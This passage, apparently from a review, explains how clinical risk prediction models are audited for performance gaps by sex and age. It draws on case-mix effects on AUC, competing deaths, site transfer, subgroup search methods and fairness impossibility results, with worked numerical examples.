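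Both scores were worse at ranking older people by risk, as measured by the concordance index, a version of AUC for events that happen over time. In Explorys, the index for the atrial fibrillation score fell from 0.721 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.566 at ages 85 to 90. For the cardiovascular score in white women, it fell from 0.655 at ages 40 to 49 to 0.580 at ages 70 to 79. The index fell with age for both scores in all three datasets, although UK Biobank had no one over 75 in the atrial fibrillation analysis. This repetition is better evidence of a decline than the narrow confidence intervals around each figure, which only account for chance within one dataset.

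The results by sex resemble those of the ankle study and are based on far more events. The atrial fibrillation score ranked patients by risk somewhat better among women than among men. But at a threshold of 5% five-year risk, sensitivity at ages 65 to 74 in Explorys was 31 percentage points lower in women (with an interval of less than a point either way), and the false positive rate was 33 points lower. The score does not include sex, but it includes height and weight, which probably explain part of the difference. The cardiovascular score has separate equations for women and men, yet at its 7.5% threshold, sensitivity at ages 50 to 59 was still 38 points lower in women than in men.

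Sensitivity was lower for women in all three datasets, and the gaps were largest in the middle age bands. Both scores give a lot of weight to age, so most of the youngest people probably fall below the threshold and most of the oldest above it, whatever their sex. At ages in between, a modest difference in predicted risk can change whether someone is flagged. This may also be why the sex gaps were smaller in UK Biobank, whose participants were younger and had much less atrial fibrillation than the American patients. The size of a sex gap therefore depends on the people tested as well as on the score.

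### Age trends in opposite directions

Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA every month for about 80% of the Scottish population. It estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors use it to find patients who might benefit from earlier care. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, audited version 3 of the score on 4.3 million people.

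The AUC was 0.77 in men and 0.78 in women. With standard errors below 0.001, Thoma and colleagues could have detected a much smaller gap. By age, the AUC was 0.76 in people aged 65 or over and 0.71 in those aged 25 or under, so this score ranked people more accurately within the older group. The audit left out the 2.3 million people between those ages, more than half of the cohort.

Thoma and colleagues found the score generally well calibrated in both sexes and both age groups. They also compared false negative rates, but they use the term for the share of people below a cutoff who then had an emergency admission or died. That share differed by less than half a percentage point between the sexes. It was higher in older people at every cutoff, by more than ten percentage points at the highest cutoffs. A good score will produce such a gap, because unflagged older people still have a higher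 risk than unflagged young people.

The kinds of admission help to explain the low AUC in young people. Among people under 25 who were admitted or died despite a predicted risk below 10%, accidents, self-harm and other external causes were markedly over-represented. Hospital and prescription records contain little that would predict accidental injuries.

The intensive-care model in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* shows the more familiar trend. The researchers tested it on 9,806 patients, of whom 1,042 died in hospital within 30 days:

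| Group | Patients | Died | AUC | Average predicted risk minus observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.955 | +0.4 points |
| Aged 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.901 | 0.0 |
| Aged 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.878 | −0.5 |
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.853 | −0.3 |
| Men | 5,555 | 10.2% | 0.903 | −0.2 |
| Women | 4,251 | 11.1% | 0.890 | 0.0 |

Besides the 0.03 limit on AUC, the audit had a calibration limit, which flagged any group whose average predicted risk differed from its observed death rate by more than 2 percentage points. Of the groups discussed here, only patients aged 80 or over were flagged, and that was for AUC. The AUC gap between the oldest and youngest bands has a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.13, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

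The AUC is 0.013 higher for men than for women. The 90% interval for this gap runs from about −0.003 to 0.028, which just fits inside a margin of 0.03, so the audit supports parity between the sexes on AUC at that margin.

The 2-point limit on calibration is more lenient for younger patients. If the model had predicted an average risk of 7.7% for patients under 50, it would have overstated their risk by a third without being flagged. The researchers also report that small average gaps hid over-prediction of up to 17 points in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

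### Case mix and AUC

Case mix is the spread of risk and illness among the patients in a group. It affects AUC even when a model makes no mistakes, as an invented example shows. A model places younger and older patients at one of two risk levels, and every risk it gives is exactly right:

| | 1,000 younger patients | 1,000 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk level | 900 patients at 2% | 500 patients at 20% |
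| Higher risk level | 100 patients at 30% | 500 patients at 40% |
| Events | 48 | 300 |
| Events at the higher level | 30 of 48 (63%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Patients without the event at the higher level | 70 of 952 (7%) | 300 of 700 (43%) |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.62 |

With two risk levels, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages above it. It is 0.16 lower in the older patients because their true risks are close together. Even the healthier half have a one-in-five chance of the event, so many people with the event rank no higher than people without it. The model is not worse for older patients, since nobody could rank them better from the same information.

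Kartoun and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their results, that risk varies less among older people. They add that age cannot help rank patients within an age band. A score based on age alone can have a high AUC in a whole population but will have an AUC of 0.5 among people who are all 70.

Equal AUCs can be just as misleading. Suppose a second model treats older patients as the first one did, but places only 50 of the 100 high-risk younger patients in its higher level, along with 50 low-risk ones. That level then contains 16 of the younger patients' 48 events instead of 30. The model's AUC is 0.62 in both age groups, so an audit that compared AUCs would pass it, even though it ranks older patients as well as possible and younger patients poorly.

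Case mix makes it harder for the Scottish score to rank people by risk among those under 25 than among older people. Nearly everyone under 25 has a low risk of emergency admission, while older people range from healthy to very frail. The reverse may be true in intensive care, where patients under 50 probably include many who will almost certainly survive and a few who are gravely ill.

### Telling case mix from a worse model

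As a check, an auditor can calculate the AUC that a group would have if all its predicted risks were correct, counting a patient with a predicted risk of 20% as one-fifth of an event and four-fifths of a non-event. For the older patients in the example, this AUC is 0.62. An observed AUC of 0.62 would mean that the narrow spread of risks explains the low figure, while an observed AUC of 0.55 would mean that the predictions are wrong in that group.

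The check cannot detect missing information. If the second model in the example gives its 100 higher-level younger patients a risk of 16% and the other 900 a risk of 3.6%, those risks match the observed frequencies, and the AUC calculated from them equals the observed 0.62. The model therefore passes, although it misses half of the high-risk patients.

To find that fault, the auditor needs to compare the model with another on the same patients, such as an existing score or a new model fitted within the group. If the other model reached 0.78 in the younger patients and 0.62 in the older ones, that would show that only the younger patients could have had better predictions. Across all patients in the intensive-care study, the established SAPS-II score reached 0.793, a simple logistic regression 0.884 and the researchers' own model 0.897. The same comparison among patients aged 80 or over would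 show whether 0.853 is poor for that group or close to the best possible with the data.

Calibration slopes should also help, because a correct score has a slope of 1 even in a group with a narrow range of risks. Kartoun and colleagues report that the slope of the atrial fibrillation score in Explorys fell from 1.222 in the youngest age band to 0.422 in the oldest. They interpret a low slope as a tendency to overestimate risk, but a score with a low slope can still predict the average risk correctly.

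But these figures are probably not ordinary calibration slopes. The paper also gives hazard ratios, which measure how many times higher the rate of atrial fibrillation is when the score is one standard deviation higher. They are 3.395 in the youngest band and 1.526 in the oldest, and their natural logarithms, 1.222 and 0.423, are almost the same as the slopes. The cardiovascular score at ages 70 to 79 shows the same match, with a slope of 0.474 and a hazard ratio of 1.606. The slopes and logarithms should match this closely only if the score's standard deviation is 1, or if the researchers had already divided the score by its standard deviation. If they did this separately in each age band, the slope would be lower in bands where people's risks are closer together, even if every prediction were correct. The published slopes therefore can't show whether the score is worse in old age or whether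 older people's risks are just harder to tell apart.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* raises the same problem with a model trained on 15,685 participants in one US health survey and tested on 1.29 million in another. The AUC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39, 0.728 at ages 40 to 59 and 0.607 at 60 and over. The paper concludes that the model gives older people worse scores. That may be true, but age was the model's most important predictor and can contribute less within a single age band, and the paper does not report calibration by age.

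The same paper calls performance in men and women comparable because the difference between their AUCs, 0.723 and 0.712, has a p-value of 0.142. That p-value cannot be right, because the published interval around each AUC extends only 0.002 either way, which makes the gap more than seven standard errors. Performance may well be comparable, but a better reason to think so is that the whole interval around the gap lies within 0.02 of zero.

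### Deaths from other causes

Someone who dies of cancer at 86 cannot develop atrial fibrillation at 88. Statisticians call such a death a competing event, and these deaths matter most in old age. Many models treat a person who dies as if observation had stopped and the predicted event might still have followed. They therefore estimate the risk in an imaginary population in which nobody dies of anything else.

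Suppose 4% of living people without atrial fibrillation develop it each year, at a constant rate h of 0.04, and that they die of other causes at a constant rate d. The share who develop it within five years is

h/(h + d) × (1 − e^(−5(h + d)))

If nobody died, the share would be 18.1%. With a death rate of 0.005 a year, typical of a younger group, it is 17.9%. With a death rate of 0.15 a year, as in a very old group, it is 12.9%. A model that ignores deaths predicts 18.1% for everyone, which is nearly right for the younger group and 40% too high for the older one. A doctor who used this model to decide on a preventive drug for an old patient would overestimate the drug's benefit. The same error can distort a comparison between the sexes, because men die earlier than women on average.

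Neither heart score models death as a competing event, and Kartoun and colleagues did not adjust for it. Explorys has no dates of death. In the atrial fibrillation analysis, 1.6% of people in UK Biobank and 0.3% at Mass General Brigham died during follow-up, and the researchers considered these shares too low to matter. But both are averages over cohorts with a mean age of about 60, so they are a poor guide to deaths among people over 85. The 0.3% also seems too low for a cohort with that mean age and a median follow-up of five years, so the records may have missed many deaths.

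An audit can account for competing deaths by comparing predicted risk with the share of the whole group who had the event, counting people who died first as not having had it. The Scottish audit avoided the problem by counting death as an event alongside emergency admission, so an accurate risk of 30% includes the chance of dying without an admission.

### Parity at one site

In 2019 DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on the records of 703,782 US veterans, 94% of them men. The model predicted 56.0% of the episodes in men and 44.8% in women.

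Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, built a simplified version, because DeepMind had not released the original. They trained it on veterans and tested it both on other veterans and at the University of Michigan, where half of the patients were women. They then updated it with a fifth of the Michigan records, which added 10 decision trees to the original 160, and tested it again in both places. Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral dissertation, gives these AUCs for severe injury, in which creatinine in the blood at least triples or the patient needs dialysis:

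| Model | Tested at | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on veterans | Veterans' hospitals | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.128 |
| Trained on veterans | Michigan | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.064 |
| Updated with Michigan data | Michigan | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.030 |
| Updated with Michigan data | Veterans' hospitals | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.137 |

An auditor at Michigan with a tolerance of 0.05 would have passed the updated model, but the same model had a gap more than four times as large at the veterans' hospitals.

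The size of that last gap is much less certain than it appears in the table. The model makes a new prediction every six hours, and the published intervals treat each prediction as a separate patient. Only 94 women in the whole veterans' cohort developed severe injury, so the fifth of the cohort that Cao used for testing probably included about 19 of them. Counting each woman once gives an interval that extends about 0.13 on either side of the women's AUC, which is almost the size of the gap. The veterans' data therefore do not prove that the gap is large, but they do not support parity either.

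For kidney injury of any severity, which had many more events, the updated model ranked risk slightly more accurately in women than in men at Michigan (0.854 for women, 0.849 for men), but more accurately in men at the veterans' hospitals (0.818 for men, 0.789 for women).

To test whether case mix explained the difference between the women at the two sites, Cao's dissertation also describes resampling the Michigan women to match the women veterans on average age, the share who were white, and the shares with chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The model's performance still differed. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, an account for general readers, suggests as an explanation that the veterans' hospitals may treat women and men differently. That is possible, but matching on four averages leaves many other differences between the two groups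 of women.

The choice of patients can change a gap even when the site stays the same. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* compares a new model for people with type 2 diabetes with PREVENT, a set of risk equations developed for people without cardiovascular disease. The sex gap in concordance for PREVENT was 0.019 in all the test patients and 0.002 in those without earlier cardiovascular disease. The new model's gap was 0.006 in both. An audit of gaps alone would favor PREVENT in the second group, even though it ranked patients by risk less accurately than the new model in every sex and ethnic group. PREVENT's concordance in those groups was between 0.541 and 0.600, and the new model's was between 0.610 and 0.674.

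The intensive-care researchers audited their model by sex and age only at the Boston hospital whose records they had used to train it. Without retraining, the same version had an AUC of 0.832 in Bern, 0.775 at Stanford and 0.722 across 208 US hospitals. All three are far below 0.867, the limit that triggered a flag for a single age group in Boston. The average predicted risk was also 3.0 points too high at Stanford and 2.6 points too high in the 208 hospitals, enough for a calibration flag. Much of the loss came from missing data, as the 208 hospitals could supply only 18% of the model's inputs. If different measurements are missing for older and younger patients, the gap by age could grow or shrink, and the Boston audit cannot show which.

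A new version of a model also needs a new audit. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* introduces version 4 of the Scottish score, which its developers built with different methods and intended for use across the country. Version 3 had nearly equal AUCs for men and women, which is a reason to expect the same of version 4 but doesn't establish it.

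### Searching for badly served groups

All the audits above chose their groups beforehand, so they could miss a problem that affects only women with a particular illness. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) propose an "unfairness tree", which searches many patient characteristics for groups in which predicted and actual outcomes disagree.

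The algorithm orders the patients by one characteristic, such as age. At each age, it compares the share of all events that occurred in patients up to that age with those patients' share of the total predicted risk. If patients under 60 had 30% of the deaths but 40% of the predicted risk, the gap at 60 is 10 points. The largest gap at any age is the test statistic. The algorithm shuffles the outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. It repeats the whole procedure for every characteristic, picks the one with the strongest evidence after a correction for multiple tests, and splits the patients where the gap is largest. It then searches each part in the same way, up to five levels deep.

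Like *FairTree*, the method doesn't need age bands, and its successive splits can also find combinations such as older women with low blood pressure. But because it compares shares, it will miss an error that affects everyone equally. If a score made every risk 50% too high, the method would find no gap, so the auditor still has to check overall calibration.

Neher and Wolfson also deal with a problem that affects most audits of models in use. If doctors treat the patients with high predicted risks and the treatment works, fewer of them have the event, and the model seems to overestimate risk. Their algorithm estimates what would have happened without the treatment. This works only if the data record everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, which is plausible in a randomised trial but doubtful in ordinary hospital records.

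In simulations with 1,000 patients and no unfairness, the algorithm made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the simulated model had large errors in certain groups, the algorithm split in 94% of runs and usually found the right characteristics. With small errors, it found the right characteristics in only 6% of runs. For a patient in both affected groups with a true risk of 20%, the small errors raised the prediction to about 22% and the large errors raised it to about 29%. A tree with no splits is therefore little evidence of parity when the sample is small.

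Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in the early 1990s. They fitted six models of death within 30 days, with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, which grades signs of heart failure, appeared repeatedly in the trees, so the usual choice of sex and age was reasonable. But most of the groups combined three or more characteristics. One of the more elaborate models misjudged risk in two groups that a comparison of women with men would not have found. It underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, and overestimated it in 5,993 patients in the United States with milder heart attacks.

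The errors that such a search finds are likely to be exaggerated, as is the largest gap among many cells. Neher and Wolfson call their estimates exploratory and give no confidence intervals. But they set aside a fifth of the patients as a check, and the errors in the groups the algorithm had found were strongly correlated with the errors in the same groups among the set-aside patients, especially once they dropped groups of fewer than 50. An auditor reporting the size of an error in such a group should estimate it from the set-aside patients only.

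## Why equal error rates do not imply equally good predictions

With data on enough patients, an auditor can measure the gap in error rates between two groups almost exactly. But that measurement does not show whether the predictions are equally good for both groups, because an error rate depends on the patients as well as the model, and errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm.

### The direction of an error

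Suppose a model estimates blood pressure 5 units too high in every woman and 5 units too low in every man. The mean absolute error is 5 in both sexes, so the gap is zero. If doctors start treatment at an estimated pressure of 140, women whose true pressure is between 135 and 140 get a drug they do not need, and men between 140 and 145 miss one they do need. The mean signed error, which keeps the plus or minus, shows the problem because it is +5 in women and −5 in men.

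Models that estimate age from brain scans make errors of this kind, and *Mind the gap* explains why with an extreme case. A model that learns nothing from the scans does best by giving everyone the median age, which is too high for young people and too low for old ones. More accurate models make smaller errors in the same directions. In *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis*, the correlation between people's ages and their signed errors was −0.241. A correction brought it to −0.033 but raised the mean absolute error from 2.81 to 2.89. An auditor who looked only at mean absolute error would conclude that the correction had made the model slightly worse.

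Predicted risks can also be wrong in opposite directions for different groups. *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* tested CAIDE, a dementia risk score. Predicted and observed risks agreed well across the whole cohort, but at higher risk levels the score overestimated risk in women and underestimated it in men. The evidence is stronger for women (p = 0.013) than for men (p = 0.205).

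Signed errors can also hide problems, because they can cancel within a group. If a model overestimates the risk of healthy women by 5 points and underestimates that of frail women by 5 points, the average error for women may be zero. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) give the same warning about signed calibration error in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. An auditor therefore has to check signed errors at several levels of risk.

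### Equal error rates and unequal predictive values

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 75% in both younger and older patients, and that the outcome occurs in 25% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Events | 500 | 600 |
| Events flagged | 375 | 450 |
| False alarms | 375 | 350 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 56% |
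| Unflagged patients who have the event | 125 of 1,250 (10%) | 150 of 1,200 (12.5%) |

If a model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in older and younger patients, an audit of those rates would find no gap. But if the condition is more common in older patients, an older patient is more likely to have it than a younger patient with the same result, whether that result is a flag or no flag.

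The difference in positive predictive value grows as prevalences move apart. In the Stanford hospital records that Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah used, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. If a model had 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity in both age groups, 2% of the younger patients it flagged would die, compared with 11% of the older ones. In the same records, 1.6% of women and 2.7% of men died, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give positive predictive values of 4.7% and 7.7%.

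Prevalence usually differs by age because damage and disease build up over a lifetime. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the event rate rose from 26.5% to 59.9% across the age bands. Differences by sex can come from biology, habits such as smoking, or who ends up in the data. The Stanford women probably include many who came to hospital to give birth, which would lower their death rate. The size of the difference also depends on the outcome. Readmission within 30 days was almost as common at ages 18 to 29 (4.6%) as at 75 to 89 (5.5%), so the conflict would be mild for a readmission model.

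Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict as an equation. In a group of n patients with prevalence p, the model flags n × p × sensitivity events. For each of those it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the false alarms by the n × (1 − p) patients without the event gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

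If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false alarms. If an auditor also required a PPV of 50% for the older patients in the table, their false positive rate at the same sensitivity would have to rise from 25% to 32%, adding 100 false alarms without catching any more events.

### Conditions that no score can meet together

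Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the risks themselves, so it does not depend on a threshold. Both papers respond to a dispute over a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, but the arithmetic holds for any prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions:

- The risks are calibrated within each group.
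- Patients who have the event get the same average risk in both groups.
- Patients who do not have the event get the same average risk in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if prevalence is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, the predicted risks add up to the number of events. If y is the average risk of patients with the event and x is the average risk of those without it, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives

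x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose a model is calibrated in both age groups, the outcome's prevalence is 20% in younger patients and 40% in older ones, and patients who develop the outcome have an average predicted risk of 0.5 in both groups. Then the average predicted risk among patients who stay well must be 0.125 in the younger group and 0.333 in the older one. For a calibrated model, both averages can match across the groups only if the prevalences are equal or every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score that comes close to calibration and to matching both averages needs nearly equal prevalences or nearly perfect prediction.

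Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that calibrated risks and equal error rates can coexist, because calibration concerns the risks and error rates concern the decisions people base on them. People sometimes overlook this when they interpret this theorem. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, but usually only if those decisions differ from the ones that would be best given the risks.

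### Four ways in which groups differ

The impossibility results show that some gap must exist, but not which gaps an auditor should expect from a good model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) address this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* by considering the best possible predictor, which gives each patient the true frequency of the outcome among patients with the same recorded data. Even this predictor generally performs unequally across groups whose data or outcomes differ, and which kind of parity still holds depends on how the groups differ.

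Under covariate shift, the groups have different characteristics, but the same characteristics carry the same risk. Smoking and lung cancer in women and men come close to this. *Smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer in women and men* (O'Keeffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) pooled cohorts of about 7 million people. In Asia, typically fewer than 10% of the women and more than 50% of the men smoked. Smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 6.99 in women and 7.33 in men. Pure covariate shift would also require women and men with the same smoking history to have the same absolute risk, which is disputed. *Sex Difference and Smoking Effect of Lung Cancer Incidence in Asian Population* found more lung cancer in men than in women at the same level of smoking.

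Under outcome shift, the groups have the same mix of characteristics, but the same characteristics carry different risks in each group. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite an analysis in which smoking raised the risk of coronary heart disease more in women than in men. A model that ignored sex would underestimate the harm of smoking in women and overestimate it in men.

Label shift means that an outcome is more common in one group than in another, but its signs are the same in both groups, and people without it also look alike in the data. For example, hip fractures are far more common at 80 than at 50. If broken hips look the same on an X-ray at both ages, and so do unbroken ones, the two age groups differ only by label shift.

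In presentation shift, an outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. For example, older people with pneumonia often have no fever, so a model that relies on temperature will detect the disease more easily in younger patients.

The table shows which kind of parity the best possible model is guaranteed to have under each kind of difference between the groups. Equal calibration means that a given predicted risk corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in both groups. Equal error rates mean that both groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate at every threshold.

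| Difference between the groups | Model without sex or age as an input | Model with it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Equal calibration | Equal calibration |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Equal calibration |
| Label shift | Equal error rates | Equal calibration |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Equal calibration |
| Covariate and outcome shift, or label and presentation shift | Neither | Equal calibration |

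Of these cases, only label shift produces equal error rates, and it does so for any model that ignores the group, including a bad one. Most real comparisons by age probably involve several of these differences at once, and most clinical models use age as an input, so there is little theoretical reason to expect a good model to have equal sensitivity across age groups.

### A better model that fails the audit

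Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of difference, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. In the label-shift simulation, a single measurement averages 1 in people with the outcome and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. The outcome occurs in half of one group and a tenth of the other, and the model flags anyone with a risk of at least 50%. Calling the groups older and younger patients, these settings imply the following results for the best possible model with and without age:

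| | Older, age ignored | Younger, age ignored | Older, age used | Younger, age used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% | 84% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 51% | 84% | 74% |
| Missed events and false alarms per 1,000 patients | 180 | 98 | 159 | 70 |

The model that ignores age has no gap in either error rate, so it passes an audit at any tolerance. But its predicted risks are wrong for both groups. It gives every patient with a measurement of 1 a risk of 76%, when the true risk is 88% for an older patient and 45% for a younger one. The model that uses age gets every risk right and makes fewer errors in both groups, yet it would fail almost any audit because of its 38-point gap in sensitivity. The error counts treat a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, as a 50% threshold implies.

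In the covariate-shift simulation, the model's risk estimates are exactly correct. At a 50% threshold, it detects about 60% of the events in one group and about 4% in the other, because few people in the second group have a risk above 50%.

The simulations also compared models trained with and without group membership as an input. Including it generally improved predictions overall and within each group, except under covariate shift or when the group could already be inferred from the other data. Calibration also improved, but sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse. An auditor who checked only sensitivity could therefore reject a change that improved predictions in every group.

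### Weighting patients to explain a gap

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to find out what explains a gap. The auditor picks a possible explanation, which can be the patients' characteristics, the outcome or the predicted risk. To test whether characteristics explain the women's results, the auditor weights every patient in the test set in proportion to the probability that someone with that patient's characteristics is a woman. The weighted test set then has the women's mix of characteristics. If the model performs as well on the weighted set as on the women alone, their characteristics explain why their results differ from everyone else's.

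Suppose a lung cancer model catches 90% of cancers in smokers and 50% in non-smokers, whatever their sex, and smoking carries the same risk in both sexes. If smokers account for 80% of the men's cancers and 50% of the women's, sensitivity is 82% in men and 70% in women. Reweighting the whole test set to match the women's smoking mix also gives a sensitivity of 70%, so the difference in smoking explains the entire gap.

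An explained gap may still point to a problem. The model in this example misses half of the cancers in non-smokers, and the weighting cannot show whether a better model would find them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Under covariate shift, any model that does not use sex gives women and men with the same data the same predictions, however poor, so it will pass an evaluation weighted by characteristics.

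In the simulations, the weighted evaluation generally matched the theory's predictions. Weighting by characteristics removed the gaps under covariate shift, and weighting by outcome removed them under label shift for models that ignored the group. The real-data test used California census records rather than clinical data, and compared groups by race and ethnicity. People's characteristics explained more of the gaps in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these records, so the test shows that auditors can apply the method to real data but not that its explanations are correct.

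All of this assumes that the test patients represent the people the model will serve. One simulation drops that assumption by keeping 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Something similar would happen if women with a disease reached hospital less often than men with it. For someone with a true risk of 50%, the best model for the remaining people would predict about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Both predictions would look perfectly calibrated in the hospital's own data, so an audit there could not find the error.

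### Parity without good predictions

A model that never flags anyone has a sensitivity of 0% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it has no gaps in these rates. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on classification with little data, notes that such constant predictions can satisfy equal sensitivity trivially. When prevalence is equal across groups, a score that assigns every patient the average risk meets all three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, even though it does not distinguish between patients.

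A developer can also reach parity by making the model worse for the group it serves better. If a model catches 90% of events in men and 80% in women, discarding one in nine of the men's flags at random closes the gap without catching any more events in women. The separate thresholds in the ankle study had a similar effect, because most of the gain in parity came from missing more of the men's reinjuries.

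Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested how often this happens when developers build parity into training. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death, long stays and readmission, using records from Stanford, an intensive-care database and a US insurance database of about 8 million patients. During training they penalised differences in predicted risk between groups, testing ten penalty strengths in 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping (sex, age, or race and ethnicity). When the penalty targeted equal error rates, performance fell steadily in all groups as the penalty grew, with few exceptions. For readmission at Stanford, one penalty cut their measure of the differences in predicted risk between age groups from 0.041 to 0.001, but it greatly reduced the AUC in every age group. For sex, the strongest penalty increased the measured difference between readmitted women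 and men from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

These results may overstate how much performance is lost by enforcing parity. The researchers note that training with parity as a fixed constraint might reduce performance less than their penalties did. A penalty that pushed average predictions to be equal across groups, regardless of outcome, also sometimes did little harm.

Philosophers call this worry the levelling-down objection, which holds that reducing inequality is not an improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that developers cannot level a group down. In medicine, *OxEnsemble*, like Matos and colleagues, favours a minimum performance for every group, which also rules out the model that flags nobody.

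### Opposite errors inside one age band

A wide age band can hide errors in the same way as an average over both sexes. Suppose a model gives everyone aged 65 or over a risk of 15%:

| | Patients | Predicted events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65–74 | 1,000 | 150 | 100 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1,000 | 150 | 200 |
| Whole band | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated across all patients aged 65 and over. But if doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 12%, they treat everyone aged 65 to 74, although the actual risk in that group averages 10%. If they raise the threshold to 18%, they treat nobody aged 75 or over, although the actual risk in that group averages 20%.

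*Fair Enough?* (2023) describes the same problem for age discrimination. People under 30 may fare as well on average as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Narrower age bands would reveal this but make the estimates noisier.

"Women" is also a broad category, covering every age and state of health. The six heart-attack models that Neher and Wolfson fitted were generally well calibrated overall, but the simplest ones, which used only age and signs of heart failure, tended to have the most extreme errors in particular groups of patients. The groups that the search found also depended on the measure. The search for differences in calibration often split patients by country and time to treatment, while the search for differences in sensitivity relied mainly on age, sex, blood pressure and heart failure.

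### The case for comparing groups anyway

People can accept all these points and still support subgroup audits, which take little work once a test set exists because they only require filtering the patients and recalculating the results. *One Size Fits None* (2025) did this for three hospital prediction tasks and found notable drops in performance for older patients. For predicting organ transplant failure, the AUC was 0.96 in younger patients and 0.93 in older ones, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flags are correct, fell from 0.72 to 0.51. Part of that fall may come from a difference in prevalence, but anyone planning to use the model for older patients would want to know about it.

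*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that Sybil, a deep-learning model that reads chest scans, had an AUC of 0.88 in women and 0.81 in men. Another model scored 0.89 in both sexes, which suggests that men were not simply harder to rank. With thresholds set to catch 90% of cancers, every model's specificity was 7 to 12 points lower in older people. In theory, even a good model would have such a gap if the older people had higher risks. The researchers then tested whether clinical differences between the groups could account for the gaps.

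Checking calibration within groups avoids part of the problem with error rates. The best possible model with sex and age as inputs is calibrated in every group, however the groups differ. A real calibration error in women therefore means that their predictions could be improved with the same data, which a gap in sensitivity does not show. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.00 in both women and men. The average distance between predicted and observed risk was about one percentage point in each sex, so the ratios did not result from large errors canceling out.

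Good calibration does not guarantee useful predictions. A model that gives every woman the average risk for women and every man the average risk for men is perfectly calibrated by sex, but it cannot separate high-risk from low-risk patients of the same sex. Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for both similar calibration in each group and a similar ability to separate patients with the outcome from those without it. The second requirement again relies on the AUC, which depends on case mix.

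Calibration error is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. The usual method sorts patients into about ten bins by predicted risk and averages the differences between predicted and observed frequencies. Chance alone makes these differences larger in small groups. For a perfectly calibrated model with risks around 20%, the average difference would be about 0.10 with 100 patients and 0.03 with 1,000. An auditor could easily conclude that the model served the smaller group worse. Petersen and colleagues propose a measure that reduces this bias. Roy and colleagues add that average calibration error understates the worst errors and can lead an auditor to focus on the wrong characteristic, such as sex when the largest errors are by age.

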